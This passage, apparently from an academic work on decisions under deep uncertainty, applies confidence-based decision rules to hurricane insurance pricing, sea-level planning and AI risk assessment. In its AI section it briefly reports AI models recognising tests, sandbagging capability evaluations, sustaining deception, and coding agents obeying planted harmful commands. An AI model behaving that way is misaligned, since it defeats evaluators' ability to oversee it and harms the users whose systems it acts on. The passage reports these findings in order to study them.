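The insurance study came out of a collaboration with scientists at a large British-regulated insurer that covers American property against hurricanes. Such insurers need to estimate the probability that a hurricane will hit a given stretch of coast, and they usually buy that estimate from a modelling firm. One leading firm, Risk Management Solutions, uses an ensemble of 13 models. The ensemble is proprietary, so Roussos and colleagues reconstructed its structure from published descriptions.

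The ensemble uses two basic methods to predict landfalls. One extrapolates from past landfalls, and the other predicts how many storms will form in the Atlantic and multiplies by the share that usually reach land. Each is run with and without the influence of Indian and Pacific Ocean temperatures on Atlantic winds, which makes four models. Each of these four has two further variants, based on competing explanations of why the 1970s and 1980s had few hurricanes. One variant assumes a natural cycle in the Atlantic, which could bring another quiet period. The other assumes that particles in the air, mainly from volcanoes, cooled the sea, which gives no reason to expect the quiet to return. These eight variants bring the total to 12, and the thirteenth model assumes a constant long-term rate for comparison.

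The firm averages the models' outputs, weighting each model by how well it predicts five-year stretches of the past 50 years. Roussos and colleagues object that there is too little data for this. The standard database has about 300 storms, a third of them major hurricanes, and far fewer for any one region. The British regulator wants insurers to fail at most once in 200 years, but usable records cover at most 120 years. The weights also depend on the scoring rule, and experts disagree about which rule to use.

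Even a well-founded average leaves out how far the models disagree. Ten models that all give 0.72% can have the same average as ten that range from 0.1% to 2%, and expected utility treats the two cases alike. Underwriters told Roussos and colleagues that they make up for this by multiplying the average by some factor above 1. Managers with little knowledge of the modelling usually choose the factor.

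### Pricing one contract

In the worked example, an insurer sells a single contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021 and nothing otherwise. The premium has to cover the expected payout and the annual cost of the capital that the insurer holds in reserve. The reserve equals the full $100,000 and costs 5% a year, so if *p* is the probability of a strike, the minimum price is

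$$\pi = 0.05\times 100{,}000 + 100{,}000\,p = 5{,}000+100{,}000\,p$$

Ten models supply values of *p*. In order of their scores, best first, they are:

| Model | Probability of a strike | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70% | 23.7% |
| 2 | 0.71% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 0.68% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 0.74% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 0.76% | 11.5% |
| 6 | 0.61% | 7.3% |
| 7 | 0.83% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 0.86% | 3.0% |
| 9 | 0.91% | 1.7% |
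| 10 | 0.92% | 1.6% |

The weighted average is 0.72%. The confidence method replaces the averaging with five steps:

1. *Build nested ranges.* The insurer starts from the best model's 0.70% and adds the others in order of score. Five models give a range of 0.68–0.76%, and nine give 0.61–0.91%.
2. *Group the ranges into confidence levels.* The insurer first thinks of calling up to four models low confidence, five to seven medium and eight to ten high. But the modellers doubt model 8, because they built it for a different region. The insurer doesn't want a decision to depend on it, so it moves the boundary and counts eight models as medium.
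3. *Set the stakes.* The contract is the insurer's whole business, so it could be ruined, but no lives depend on the decision. It puts the stakes at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. *Apply the cautiousness coefficient.* This insurer accepts low confidence for stakes below 0.6, requires medium confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, and requires high confidence above that. It therefore needs medium confidence, and it uses the narrowest range at that level, 0.68–0.76%.
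5. *Apply maximin.* The worst case for an insurer is the highest probability, 0.76%, so the minimum price is $5,760.

The same formula gives the price under each alternative. The last column supposes that the insurer sells 20 contracts and spreads the cost of one $100,000 reserve across them:

| Method | Probability used | One contract | Each of 20 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.70% | $5,700 | $950 |
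| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 | $970 |
| Medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 | $1,010 |
| High confidence | 0.91% | $5,910 | $1,160 |
| Average doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 | $1,690 |

With 20 contracts, the medium-confidence price is 4.1% above the price from averaging and 40% below the price from doubling. Doubling also uses a probability of 1.44%, although the highest of the ten outputs is 0.92%. The method doesn't always add a safety margin. Here the low-confidence price is lower than the price from averaging, because the best-scoring model's probability is below the average.

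This example shows that the procedure can be carried out, but not that insurers who used it would do better, since the outputs, the stakes and the coefficient are all made up. The 20-contract column also makes the method look a little better than it is. One reserve can serve 20 contracts only if a single storm won't trigger several of them, and 20 houses in Fort Lauderdale would probably be hit together.

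### How much capital to hold

Shared losses of this kind make the reserve at least as important as the premium. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, describes the standard rule. An insurer holds the smallest amount *Z* that its losses will exceed with a probability of at most κ, which in Britain is 1 in 200:

$$Z=\min\{x : P(\text{loss}>x)\le\kappa\}$$

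With several models, the most cautious version requires enough capital to pass this test under every one of them. Suppose the required amounts under three models are $40 million, $55 million and $90 million. The insurer must then hold $90 million. If medium confidence is enough, and only the first two models are in the insurer's medium-confidence set, it must hold $55 million. At a 5% cost of capital, holding the extra $35 million costs $1.75 million a year.

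Bradley argues that the existing decision rules for sets of probabilities can't settle this, because they take the set as given. He knows of only one paper that explicitly applies such a rule to insurance, Dietz and Walker (2017). It weights the worst and best cases, but the capital it recommends still depends on how many models are in the set. The theoretical literature mostly leaves open whether the size of the set should reflect the evidence or the decision maker's attitude. In Hill's model it reflects both, and Bradley bases his proposal for reserves and prices on that approach.

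### When nobody can rank the models

The worked example assumes that the scores identify the best model and rank the others reliably. Roussos and colleagues doubt that anyone can rank the real hurricane models that way, for the same reasons that make the average unreliable. They therefore propose different ways of building the chain for different situations:

| What the decision maker can identify | How to build the chain |
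|---|---|
| A best model and a reliable ranking | Add models in order of rank |
| A best model only | Add models in order of distance from its output |
| No best model, but a defensible statistical method | Centre on the average and use, say, the middle 50% and 80% of a fitted distribution |
| None of these | Use only the full range of outputs |

Adding the ten invented models in order of distance gives the same sequence as adding them in order of score, but the statistical method gives a different result. If every model counts equally, the mean is 0.77%, and the middle 50% of a normal distribution fitted to the outputs runs from about 0.71% to 0.84%. An insurer who used that range as its medium-confidence set would charge about $5,840, which is $80 more than before. Changing how the set is built changes the price twice as much as switching from averaging to the confidence method did.

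Harris's objection to sets made from separate studies is weaker for hurricanes than for climate sensitivity. Hurricane modellers work largely from the same short record, and their results differ because they interpret it in different ways. The spread of their results shows how much the probability depends on those interpretations.

The last row of the table is the hardest case, and Stainforth and colleagues argued in 2007 that global climate models belonged there. They thought the models share too many assumptions for their agreement to be strong evidence, and that further research would probably widen their range. Roussos and colleagues would give even the full range only low confidence in such a case. A planner who needs high confidence would then have to use a wider range than any model supports, which in the extreme would include every probability from 0 to 1.

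### Two sets of sea-level projections

Sea-level projections have this difficulty at the top of their range, because nobody knows how fast the ice sheets could break up. The Sixth Assessment Report therefore gives two sets of projections for 2100. One includes only processes understood with medium confidence, and the other adds ice-sheet processes understood with low confidence. The ranges are p-boxes, as described earlier.

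One of the disputed processes is marine ice cliff instability. The hypothesis is that when floating ice shelves break up, they leave tall cliffs that collapse under their own weight and expose more cliffs behind them. In 2016 DeConto and Pollard published model results in which this and related processes caused Antarctica to add a metre or more to sea level by 2100 under high emissions.

Planners' high-end figures for 2100 differ mainly in how they treat such processes. *Responses to Reviewers* and *Responses to Community Comments*, two documents from a 2024 dispute over these figures, give the background to four of them:

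| Guidance | High-end rise by 2100 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States agencies (2017), "Extreme" | 2.5 m | A 0.1% chance of exceeding 2.45 m, from Kopp and colleagues (2014) |
| California (2018), "H++" | 3.1 m | DeConto and Pollard |
| New Zealand (2017), "H+" | 1.05 m | The Fifth Assessment |
| New Zealand (2024), "H+" | 1.1 m | The Sixth Assessment's medium-confidence projections for a high-emissions scenario |

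Under New Zealand's guidance, planners use the 1.1 m figure for stress tests, which check how a plan would perform under severe conditions. They use the IPCC's low-confidence projections only for further stress tests of long-lived coastal development and of managed retreat, which means moving people and buildings inland. California told planners to use 3.1 m for any project where a rise of that size would considerably affect public health, public safety or the environment. Both governments apply more extreme scenarios where more is at stake, which resembles Hill's maxim, but they used judgement to decide which projects each scenario applies to.

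In Hill's model, the sets are nested and the smallest has the lowest confidence. The IPCC's low-confidence projections, however, cover a wider range of sea levels than its medium-confidence ones, because they include additional processes of ice loss. The low-confidence label refers to how well scientists understand those processes. It doesn't apply to the claim that sea level will stay within the wider range, which deserves at least as much confidence as the claim that it will stay within the narrower one. An analyst using both groups in Hill's model should therefore make the medium-confidence projections the inner set and put the wider range around them. She can't infer from the label whether the outer set deserves high confidence, and on the view that Roussos and colleagues take of poorly understood ensembles, the outer set may not.

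### The 2024 dispute over ice-sheet projections

In 2024 a group of researchers proposed a test for when a scientific claim justifies near-term spending on adaptation, such as building sea walls or buying land. The revised version requires that several independent lines of high-quality evidence support the claim, and that a diverse group of experts, working openly, give it medium or high confidence. The researchers' main example was the high-end Californian figure. Regulators and planners adopted it soon after DeConto and Pollard's paper, then had to adjust when scientists came to regard the underlying processes as low-confidence. The researchers argued that acting on such claims too early wastes scarce money and damages the credibility of climate science.

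Robert Kopp, who led the 2014 study in the table, replied that this amounted to ignoring deeply uncertain information and rejecting a whole field of research on how to use it. He added that experts can't agree on probabilities for future emissions either, so by the same standard hardly any climate projection beyond the next 20 or 30 years could justify action. The group answered that a claim can lack a probability without having low confidence. Many experts had examined the emissions scenarios in an open process and judged them plausible.

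The glaciologist Jeremy Bassis made a similar point about ice. He wrote that there is little evidence for any of the rules that models use to calculate how ice breaks off into the sea, and none that the edges of the ice sheets will stay where they are. If a lack of evidence disqualifies cliff collapse, it might disqualify every sea-level projection. The group replied that it accepted the IPCC's medium-confidence projections, which had passed the kind of review it was asking for. That resolves the alleged inconsistency, but it relies on the IPCC's judgement and doesn't supply the missing evidence.

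Judy Lawrence, Marjolijn Haasnoot and Robert Lempert objected to any fixed threshold. They argued that how good the science must be depends on its use, and that long-lived coastal works take so long to plan and build that waiting can be the worse mistake. The group replied that medium confidence is far short of certainty, and that none of its critics had said where the threshold should be instead.

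The two sides moved closer. In *Responses to Reviewers*, the group explains that it had revised its paper to welcome low-confidence science in plans that keep options open, as long as nobody treats it as grounds for building now. It also withdrew a claim about the American 2.5 m figure after Chris Weaver, speaking for the report's authors, pointed out that they chose the figure before DeConto and Pollard's paper appeared and would have published the same report without that paper. The group still objected to the figure, because Kopp and colleagues had obtained the 0.1% chance of such a rise by fitting a curve to the tail of the distribution, without describing a physical process that could produce it.

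What remained in dispute was how to treat decisions that can't wait, such as a wall whose height an engineer must fix this year.

### A bank that can be raised and a wall that can't

The numbers here are invented, because nobody in the dispute worked through such a decision with probabilities. Suppose the probability that sea level rises more than 1.1 m by 2100 is between 0 and 10% on the medium-confidence projections, and between 0 and 30% on the wider set. A council uses the narrower range if it could lose up to $600 million and the wider range if it could lose more.

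The council first has to protect a coastal road. A low earth bank costs $2 million, and if the sea rises by more than 1.1 m the council can raise the bank for another $10 million. A high bank costs $4 million now. The council also has to protect a harbour district with a permanent wall. A low wall costs $200 million and can't be raised, so a rise of more than 1.1 m would cause $1,000 million of damage. A high wall costs $400 million. In millions of dollars, the highest expected costs are:

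| | Low version, *p* up to 10% | Low version, *p* up to 30% | High version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth bank | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Harbour wall | 300 | 500 | 400 |

The low bank could cost at most $12 million, so the council uses the narrower range and builds the low bank. The low wall could cost $1,200 million, so the council must use the wider range, and under maximin it builds the high wall. Every figure for the wall is 100 times the figure for the bank, so, as with the bus fare and the nuclear plant, a planner who used the same range for both would have to build both low or both high.

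The group's test would lead the council to build the low wall, because it considers only the medium-confidence projections, under which that wall costs at most $300 million on average. The group wants confidence that the ice could collapse before a council spends money on the possibility, whereas Hill's rule requires confidence that a large rise is improbable before the council relies on that to build low. People who worry most about wasting public money will tend to prefer the group's test, and those who worry most about a flooded harbour will tend to prefer Hill's rule.

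The result also depends on the last step of the rule. Under the unanimity version, the low wall's expected cost is between $200 million and $500 million. This range includes the high wall's $400 million, so the council has no preference and may wait for more evidence. That is close to what the group recommends for expensive works that will probably turn out to be unnecessary.

Either version needs an upper limit on *p* in the wider set, which is the number scientists are least able to give. In 2017 several people in this dispute, including Kopp and Weaver, signed a statement that there was no consensus on how to assign probabilities to the extreme upper range. If the council has no upper limit on *p*, maximin favours the high wall whenever it costs less than $1,200 million.

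With a better design, the council may not need to decide how much confidence it requires. Suppose engineers can build the low wall on stronger foundations for $230 million and extend it for another $300 million if sea-level rise makes that necessary. Its highest expected cost is $260 million on the narrower range and $320 million on the wider one, so it beats the high wall on both.

### Looking for options that hold up across scenarios

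Planners who use decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) look for designs like the extendable wall. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence, Kopp and colleagues, 2024) describes DMDU as a family of methods for cases where experts or stakeholders can't agree on how a system works, on the probabilities, or on how to value the outcomes. The paper contrasts these methods with "predict-then-act" analysis, which starts from an agreed forecast and can tempt scientists to sound more certain than they are. DMDU analysts start with the options, test each against many plausible futures, and prefer those that do reasonably well in most of them to the one that is best for a single forecast.

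In one version, Robust Decision Making, analysts search for the conditions under which a plan fails. The United States Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used it to find ways to make water management in the Colorado River Basin less vulnerable. In another, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, planners commit to a few near-term steps and decide in advance which signals would trigger later ones. New Zealand's flood managers and the Dutch government use this approach. In the Netherlands, a group of experts follows new research and advises the government on what it might mean.

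These methods require less input from scientists than Hill's rule does. A DMDU analyst could tell the council that the low harbour wall becomes the worse choice once *p* exceeds 20%, without anyone having to estimate *p* or state their confidence in the estimate. The methods can handle several objectives at once, such as safety, cost and access to the shore, while Hill's rule needs a single utility function that already weighs them against each other. They also suit decisions made over decades, which Hill's model covers only partly, through its version that allows deferral.

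In return, they leave more to the council. Lempert and colleagues say analysis should help people deliberate, not prescribe the best decision. That works well when an extendable wall is available. If the only choice is between the fixed low wall and the fixed high one, stress tests will show that each does badly in some futures, and the council still has to choose. Hill's rule with maximin gives an answer if the council states how cautious it wants to be and scientists supply the sets.

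DMDU also faces a version of Bradley's question about sets of probabilities, which is how wide the range should be. Whether a wall holds up in every plausible future depends on whether a rise of 3.1 m is one of them. DMDU researchers can include such a scenario because testing a plan against it commits nobody to spending money. Building something to survive that rise does cost money, and Hill's maxim offers planners some guidance on when to do it. A ministry could require its largest permanent works to hold up across the widest range of projections, accept the medium-confidence range for smaller or reversible ones, and handle everything else through adaptive pathways. New Zealand's two levels of stress test are already close to this.

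Both approaches take effort to apply, however. *Responses to Community Comments*, by the researchers who proposed the medium-confidence test, notes that most communities planning for sea-level rise don't use DMDU, and that communities without the money or experience for it need something simpler. Hill's rule would be even harder for a small council, which would have to obtain nested sets, estimate its losses in every case and settle on a cautiousness coefficient before choosing a wall.

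## Checking what AI risk assessments report now

Sea-level planners can at least see which projections the IPCC made with medium confidence and which with low. A regulator might want to use Hill's rule for AI, for example to decide whether a company may release a model that could help people attack computer systems. The regulator would have to start from the findings that AI assessors publish, and those findings would have to meet the rule's four requirements.

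1. *A defined event with a date.* An analyst can't put a value on an outcome unless she knows exactly what counts as that outcome. Climate sensitivity needs no date, because it describes where warming eventually ends up. An AI finding does need one, because the chance of harm builds up over time. An event with a 2% chance each year has about an 18% chance of happening within ten years. The finding should also give the conditions, such as whether the developer's safeguards are switched on.
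2. *A probability range.* The analyst needs a floor or a ceiling, and "may" and "could" supply neither. Taken literally, "this may happen" excludes only a probability of exactly zero. Hill's sets include their own boundaries, which brings zero back, so the sentence removes nothing from any set.
3. *A ranked confidence level.* Without one, the analyst doesn't know which sets the finding narrows. The level has to belong to the finding and not to its subject, or the puzzle about sensitivities above 6 °C returns.
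4. *Consistency.* A single distribution must satisfy all the findings. The probability of a catastrophe by 2030, for example, can't exceed the probability of one by 2040.

### Five typical statements

Two international groups assess AI for governments. Over 100 experts guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the most capable general-purpose systems. A panel of 40 scientists wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which came out in July.

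Governments also see other kinds of evidence. Researchers test AI models and publish how often they succeed at something that could be dangerous. Other studies ask people for the probability of a catastrophe. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites one that put the question to superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Developers judge for themselves whether a new model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. The table tests one statement of each kind:

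| Source | Statement | Event and date | Probability range | Confidence level | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | General-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" | No date, and "a wide range" is vague | "Likely", with no number beside it | None | Nobody can check it |
| United Nations panel | "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly" | Neither | Only a direction | None | Nobody can check it |
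| Competition result cited by Bengio and colleagues | An AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | A precise test, but no event outside it | A frequency in the test | None | Checkable only against other tests |
| Survey cited by Lohn | The median superforecaster puts AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38% | Both | A single number | None | Checkable |
| Developers' tests, as Bengio and colleagues report them | Testing "could not rule out" that new models could help novices develop biological weapons | A capability, with no date | None | Perhaps implied | Nobody can check it |

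None of the five meets all the requirements. The survey comes closest, but it lacks a probability range and a grade for the evidence behind its number.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned this series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the project, has ultimate responsibility for it. The writers had full discretion over the content, so governments don't approve the summary line by line, as they do at the IPCC.

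The executive summary and the list of key developments use "likely" several times without saying what probability it means. Bengio and colleagues apply it to the automation of office work, to the failure of some safety measures, and to the use of AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where adoption rates "likely remain below 10%". The adoption finding is close to the IPCC's form because it has a measurable quantity and an upper limit. But an analyst has to guess how probable Bengio and colleagues think a rate below 10% is, whereas the IPCC's "likely" would mean a probability of 66% or more.

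"Plausible" is vaguer still. The International AI Safety Report calls it plausible that AI progress will slow or plateau by 2030, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically, which excludes almost nothing. It illustrates this range with four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, from stagnation to acceleration. Planners can use scenarios like these for stress tests, as New Zealand does with sea level, but they can't calculate an expected utility from them without probabilities. Bengio writes in the foreword that the scenarios, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, are meant to help policymakers see the range of possible outcomes despite the uncertainty.

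The assessment grades its evidence by subject. It describes the evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities as robust, which is also one of the IPCC's evidence ratings. For other risks, especially those that depend on future capabilities, it relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. But the strength of the evidence can vary widely between claims about the same subject. There may be robust evidence that criminals use AI in cyberattacks and hardly any on whether attackers will gain more from it than defenders, which the assessment calls uncertain.

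They deal with disagreement in a similar way. The introduction says that contributors "differ on some points" but doesn't list the points. On jobs, some economists expect new work to offset the losses, and others expect large falls in employment and wages, but readers don't learn how many hold each view or which view has better evidence. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on a privacy law site, notes that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control also "vary widely". The IPCC's grid would rate that as low agreement, which a decision maker could use.

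The assessment states a few findings without qualification. One is that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, meaning a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The IPCC reserves plain statements of fact for findings with overwhelming evidence. But the same paragraph of the assessment warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If the tests can miss such capabilities, the finding should probably have a confidence level below the highest.

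### The United Nations panel

The panel's mandate comes from the UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It calls for one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", along with thematic briefs when the panel wants them, and it excludes military AI. The resolution has no rules on how the panel should express uncertainty, so the panel is free to adopt a scale. The panel may also set up working groups, one of which could write the guidance.

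The preliminary report sets no scale for likelihood or confidence. In a disclaimer, the members affirm their broad agreement with the findings and add that nobody is expected to endorse every point. The IPCC rates agreement for each finding. A single statement about the whole report can't show which findings the members argued over, and a cautious government would want to treat those findings differently.

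The panel also lists areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
- the shape of the effects on jobs
- the misuse of chemistry and biology by people outside governments
- energy, water and other environmental effects
- the global supply chain for AI
- how well governance measures work
- the long-run effects on individuals and societies

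This list is the nearest thing in the report to a confidence grade. It would be useful as a warning, but the panel offers its items only as examples, so an analyst can't treat every finding missing from it as high-confidence.

The productivity forecasts show why definitions matter. The panel cites a survey in which the median forecast for the United States in 2030 is about 1.2% a year, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. In the main text, the 1.2% is AI's contribution to total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain. In a footnote, it is the growth of total factor productivity itself, which would include gains unrelated to AI. The two definitions would lead to different probabilities for the same policy.

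Similarly, the panel compares a relative employment decline of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with near-zero effects in Danish data, and takes the difference as evidence that institutions shape the outcome. That may be right, but the American figure covers only one age group in certain jobs, so part of the difference could come from measuring different things.

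The overlap between the two reports limits how much confidence a reader can gain from their agreement. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel. The computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised on the Safety Report and sit on the panel. The panel also cites the Safety Report several times, including for its account of the dilemma policymakers face. Under the IPCC's guidance, evidence is most robust when independent lines of work agree, and these two are only partly independent.

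The panel also had little time. In the United Nations transcript of the launch briefing, a speaker for the panel says that members joined in February and wrote the report in about a month and a half. Janzwood's interviews suggest that time pressure affects uncertainty language even at the IPCC, which has years to write its reports. The panel has time to settle on a scale before its first comprehensive report, which is due in 2027 according to the launch press release (United Nations, 2026).

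### Test results and expert surveys

Tests of AI models produce precise numbers, but these aren't probabilities of harm in actual use. The agent that identified 77% of the vulnerabilities did so in a competition. That figure doesn't give the probability that someone will use such an agent to break into a real company, which also depends on the safeguards, the number of attackers and how well the targets defend themselves. The United Nations panel reports that when attackers planted harmful commands in documentation and code that popular coding agents would read, the agents carried them out up to 84% of the time. That is the highest rate in the tests, not the average.

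Lohn makes the same point with two other results. Models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time in one study and recommended tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises in another. A government cannot learn from either figure how a real crisis would unfold or how far officials would defer to a machine.

Expert surveys collect direct estimates of real-world outcomes. The superforecasters in the table gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

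That answer includes an event, a date and a number, but it doesn't indicate how much evidence supports the number. This matters because expert forecasts about AI can be wrong. The United Nations panel notes that several AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, much earlier than many experts had predicted. A planner who knew this might accept the 0.38% for a small decision but want a much wider range for a large one. The published median doesn't provide that range.

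Medians can also break the consistency requirement even when every respondent is consistent. Suppose three experts each divide 100% among three mutually exclusive outcomes, as follows:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Expert 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The medians add up to 30%, but the probabilities in a distribution must add up to 100%. An analyst who builds sets from survey results should therefore use the individual answers rather than the medians.

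The individual answers differ widely on the worst outcomes. In another study that Lohn cites, a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 0.1%, and a group of concerned experts put it at 25%. A range of 0.1–25% would cover both groups' estimates, but it would reflect who took part in the study more than the state of the evidence.

### When developers "cannot rule out" a danger

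Developers have settled on a phrase that sounds like a statement of confidence for the decision they face before every major release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe this in three places with slightly different words, writing that the companies' testing "could not rule out" the possibility, that the companies "could not exclude" it, and that they were "unable to confidently rule out" it.

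Developers can use such judgements to decide who gets to use a model. The United Nations panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their internal risk thresholds, and have limited the newest models with strong cyber capabilities to selected organisations.

One way to make sense of "cannot rule out" is as a claim about the high-confidence set. This is an interpretation, since Bengio and colleagues don't describe the companies' judgements in terms of Hill's model. Let *E* be the claim that the model could meaningfully help novices develop such weapons, and let ε be the largest probability of *E* that the company would accept as negligible. Ruling *E* out with high confidence would mean that every distribution in the high-confidence set gives it a probability of at most ε. "Cannot rule out" would then mean that at least one distribution gives it more:

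$$\max_{p\in L_{\text{high}}}p(E)>\varepsilon$$

The word "confidently" in the Safety Report's version fits this reading well, and so does the way companies act on the phrase. They add safeguards unless they can be confident that the danger is absent, much as the council, under Hill's rule, builds the high harbour wall unless it can be confident that a large rise in sea level is improbable.

But the phrase would still tell a regulator much less than a finding would. Suppose she is choosing between three options, with invented utilities:

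| Option | If *E* is false | If *E* is true | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 10 | −990 | 10 − 1,000*p* |
| Release with safeguards | 6 | −94 | 6 − 100*p* |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She requires high confidence for all three and uses maximin, so only the highest probability in the high-confidence set matters. If it is below about 0.4%, she allows release without safeguards. Between 0.4% and 6%, she requires the safeguards. Above 6%, she blocks the release. If the company's ε is 1%, "cannot rule out" means that the highest probability is above 1%, which eliminates release without safeguards. It doesn't help her choose between the other two options, because the highest probability could be 2%, which calls for safeguards, or 60%, which calls for blocking the release.

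She also doesn't know ε, or that the company means the high-confidence set rather than the medium one. The United Nations panel points out that developers define their own thresholds, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. Two companies could use the same words with different standards, which is the calibration problem Hill found between the IPCC and the American intelligence agencies.

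The company's statement can also be read more plainly, as reporting only that its tests were inconclusive. A developer could truthfully say that it cannot rule out a danger whether it had run no tests or had run extensive tests that nearly ruled it out. The high-confidence range would be 0–100% for the untested model and perhaps 0–2% for the extensively tested one, so the regulator in the example would block the first and allow the second with safeguards.

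A record of all such statements and of what later testing found would begin to give the phrase a meaning regulators could use, because it would show how often a danger that a developer could not rule out turned out to be real.

A developer's statement that rules out a danger also needs a confidence grade, because that confidence depends on tests that a model may recognise as tests. The panel warns that models could deliberately perform worse on assessments of dangerous capabilities, either on instruction or on their own. A claim that a model is below a threshold may therefore deserve only medium confidence, even if the model stayed below it in every test.

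### Proposals for grading AI findings

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to use the IPCC's two scales in AI assessment, though one may exist. The two international reports contain no direct argument for or against the idea, but some of their content is relevant to it.

Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may choose measures that don't work if they act early, or act too late if they wait for conclusive evidence. Governments that have to decide before the evidence is conclusive need to know how strong it is on each question, which is a good reason to grade findings one by one. The panel's mandate to document both consensus and disagreement is another reason to do so.

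Other remarks suggest why the panel might hesitate to report confidence levels. It writes that the field moves so fast that any snapshot requires a commitment to revise it. A confidence level could go out of date within months. Evidence on the most serious risks is also thin. Under the IPCC's guidance, a team with limited evidence and low agreement should report only its ratings of evidence and agreement, so many of the findings that governments care about most might get no confidence level or probability. Those ratings would still give readers more information than they have now.

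Lohn proposes a different addition. He thinks that uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes mostly from ignorance and not from chance, and that a single probability hides the difference. Experts should still give a probability, in his view, but policymakers should also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. The answers give three shares that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). From these he calculates

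$$\text{Belief}=C,\qquad \text{Plausibility}=1-N,\qquad \text{probability}=\frac{C}{C+N}$$

His example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides that nobody has seen. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. The probability estimated from the visible sides is 1/3.

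Applied to the sceptics and the concerned experts, the method shows that a gap of 250 times needn't come from different evidence for catastrophe. Nobody asked the two groups Lohn's extra questions, but these shares would fit their answers:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned experts | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

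On these figures, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much anyone knows. A study of the same two groups suggests the disagreement is broader. The concerned experts gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

Lohn's two questions would be easy to add to a survey, and they would improve on a bare probability. But Hill's model needs more than one set of probabilities, and the answers would give at most one, because Belief and Plausibility can serve as the ends of a single range. Lohn warns that even this reading can fail when sources conflict. With a single set, the model reduces to maximin, and a planner deciding about a small pilot project would have to use the same range as one deciding about a national ban.

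An analyst could adapt the method to produce several ranges. Lohn lets her discount an expert's estimate by multiplying *C* and *N* by a reliability and assigning the rest to ignorance. An expert who is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of none gives a range of exactly 20% at full reliability, 12–52% at a reliability of 0.6, and 6–76% at 0.3. These ranges are nested, as Hill requires. But someone would have to decide which reliability counts as medium confidence and which as high, and the IPCC dropped such numbers from its confidence scale in 2010.

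Combining experts' estimates causes more trouble. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If the remainders represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule puts both Belief and Plausibility at 4.2%, and another puts Belief at 3% and Plausibility at 32%. Lohn calls this variety of results an important shortcoming. It also shows that "15%" and "20%" convey little until the experts explain what they meant by the remainder.

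## Writing AI risk findings that the decision rule can use

None of the five AI statements in the previous section meets every requirement of Hill's rule, but some of the evidence behind AI assessments is good enough to support findings that would. A randomised trial from 2025 is useful for practising how to write them. Researchers gave chatbots to beginners in a biology laboratory and measured whether the chatbots helped. AI assessors have mostly had to guess this from written tests.

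An author team could draft findings from such a trial in six steps. The first five follow the IPCC's guidance and the two-level reporting that Bradley and colleagues propose. The sixth is added for AI, where evidence goes out of date quickly.

1. *Define the event.* Name the models, the users, the task, the point of comparison and the period.
2. *State a range at one confidence level.* Start with the level that fits the evidence most naturally.
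3. *Widen the range until the evidence justifies a higher level.* Publish both ranges.
4. *Check consistency.* Make sure that one probability distribution satisfies all the findings.
5. *Record the evidence.* List what supports each range and what counts against it.
6. *Set an expiry date.* Tell readers when to stop using the finding for current models.

### The biology trial

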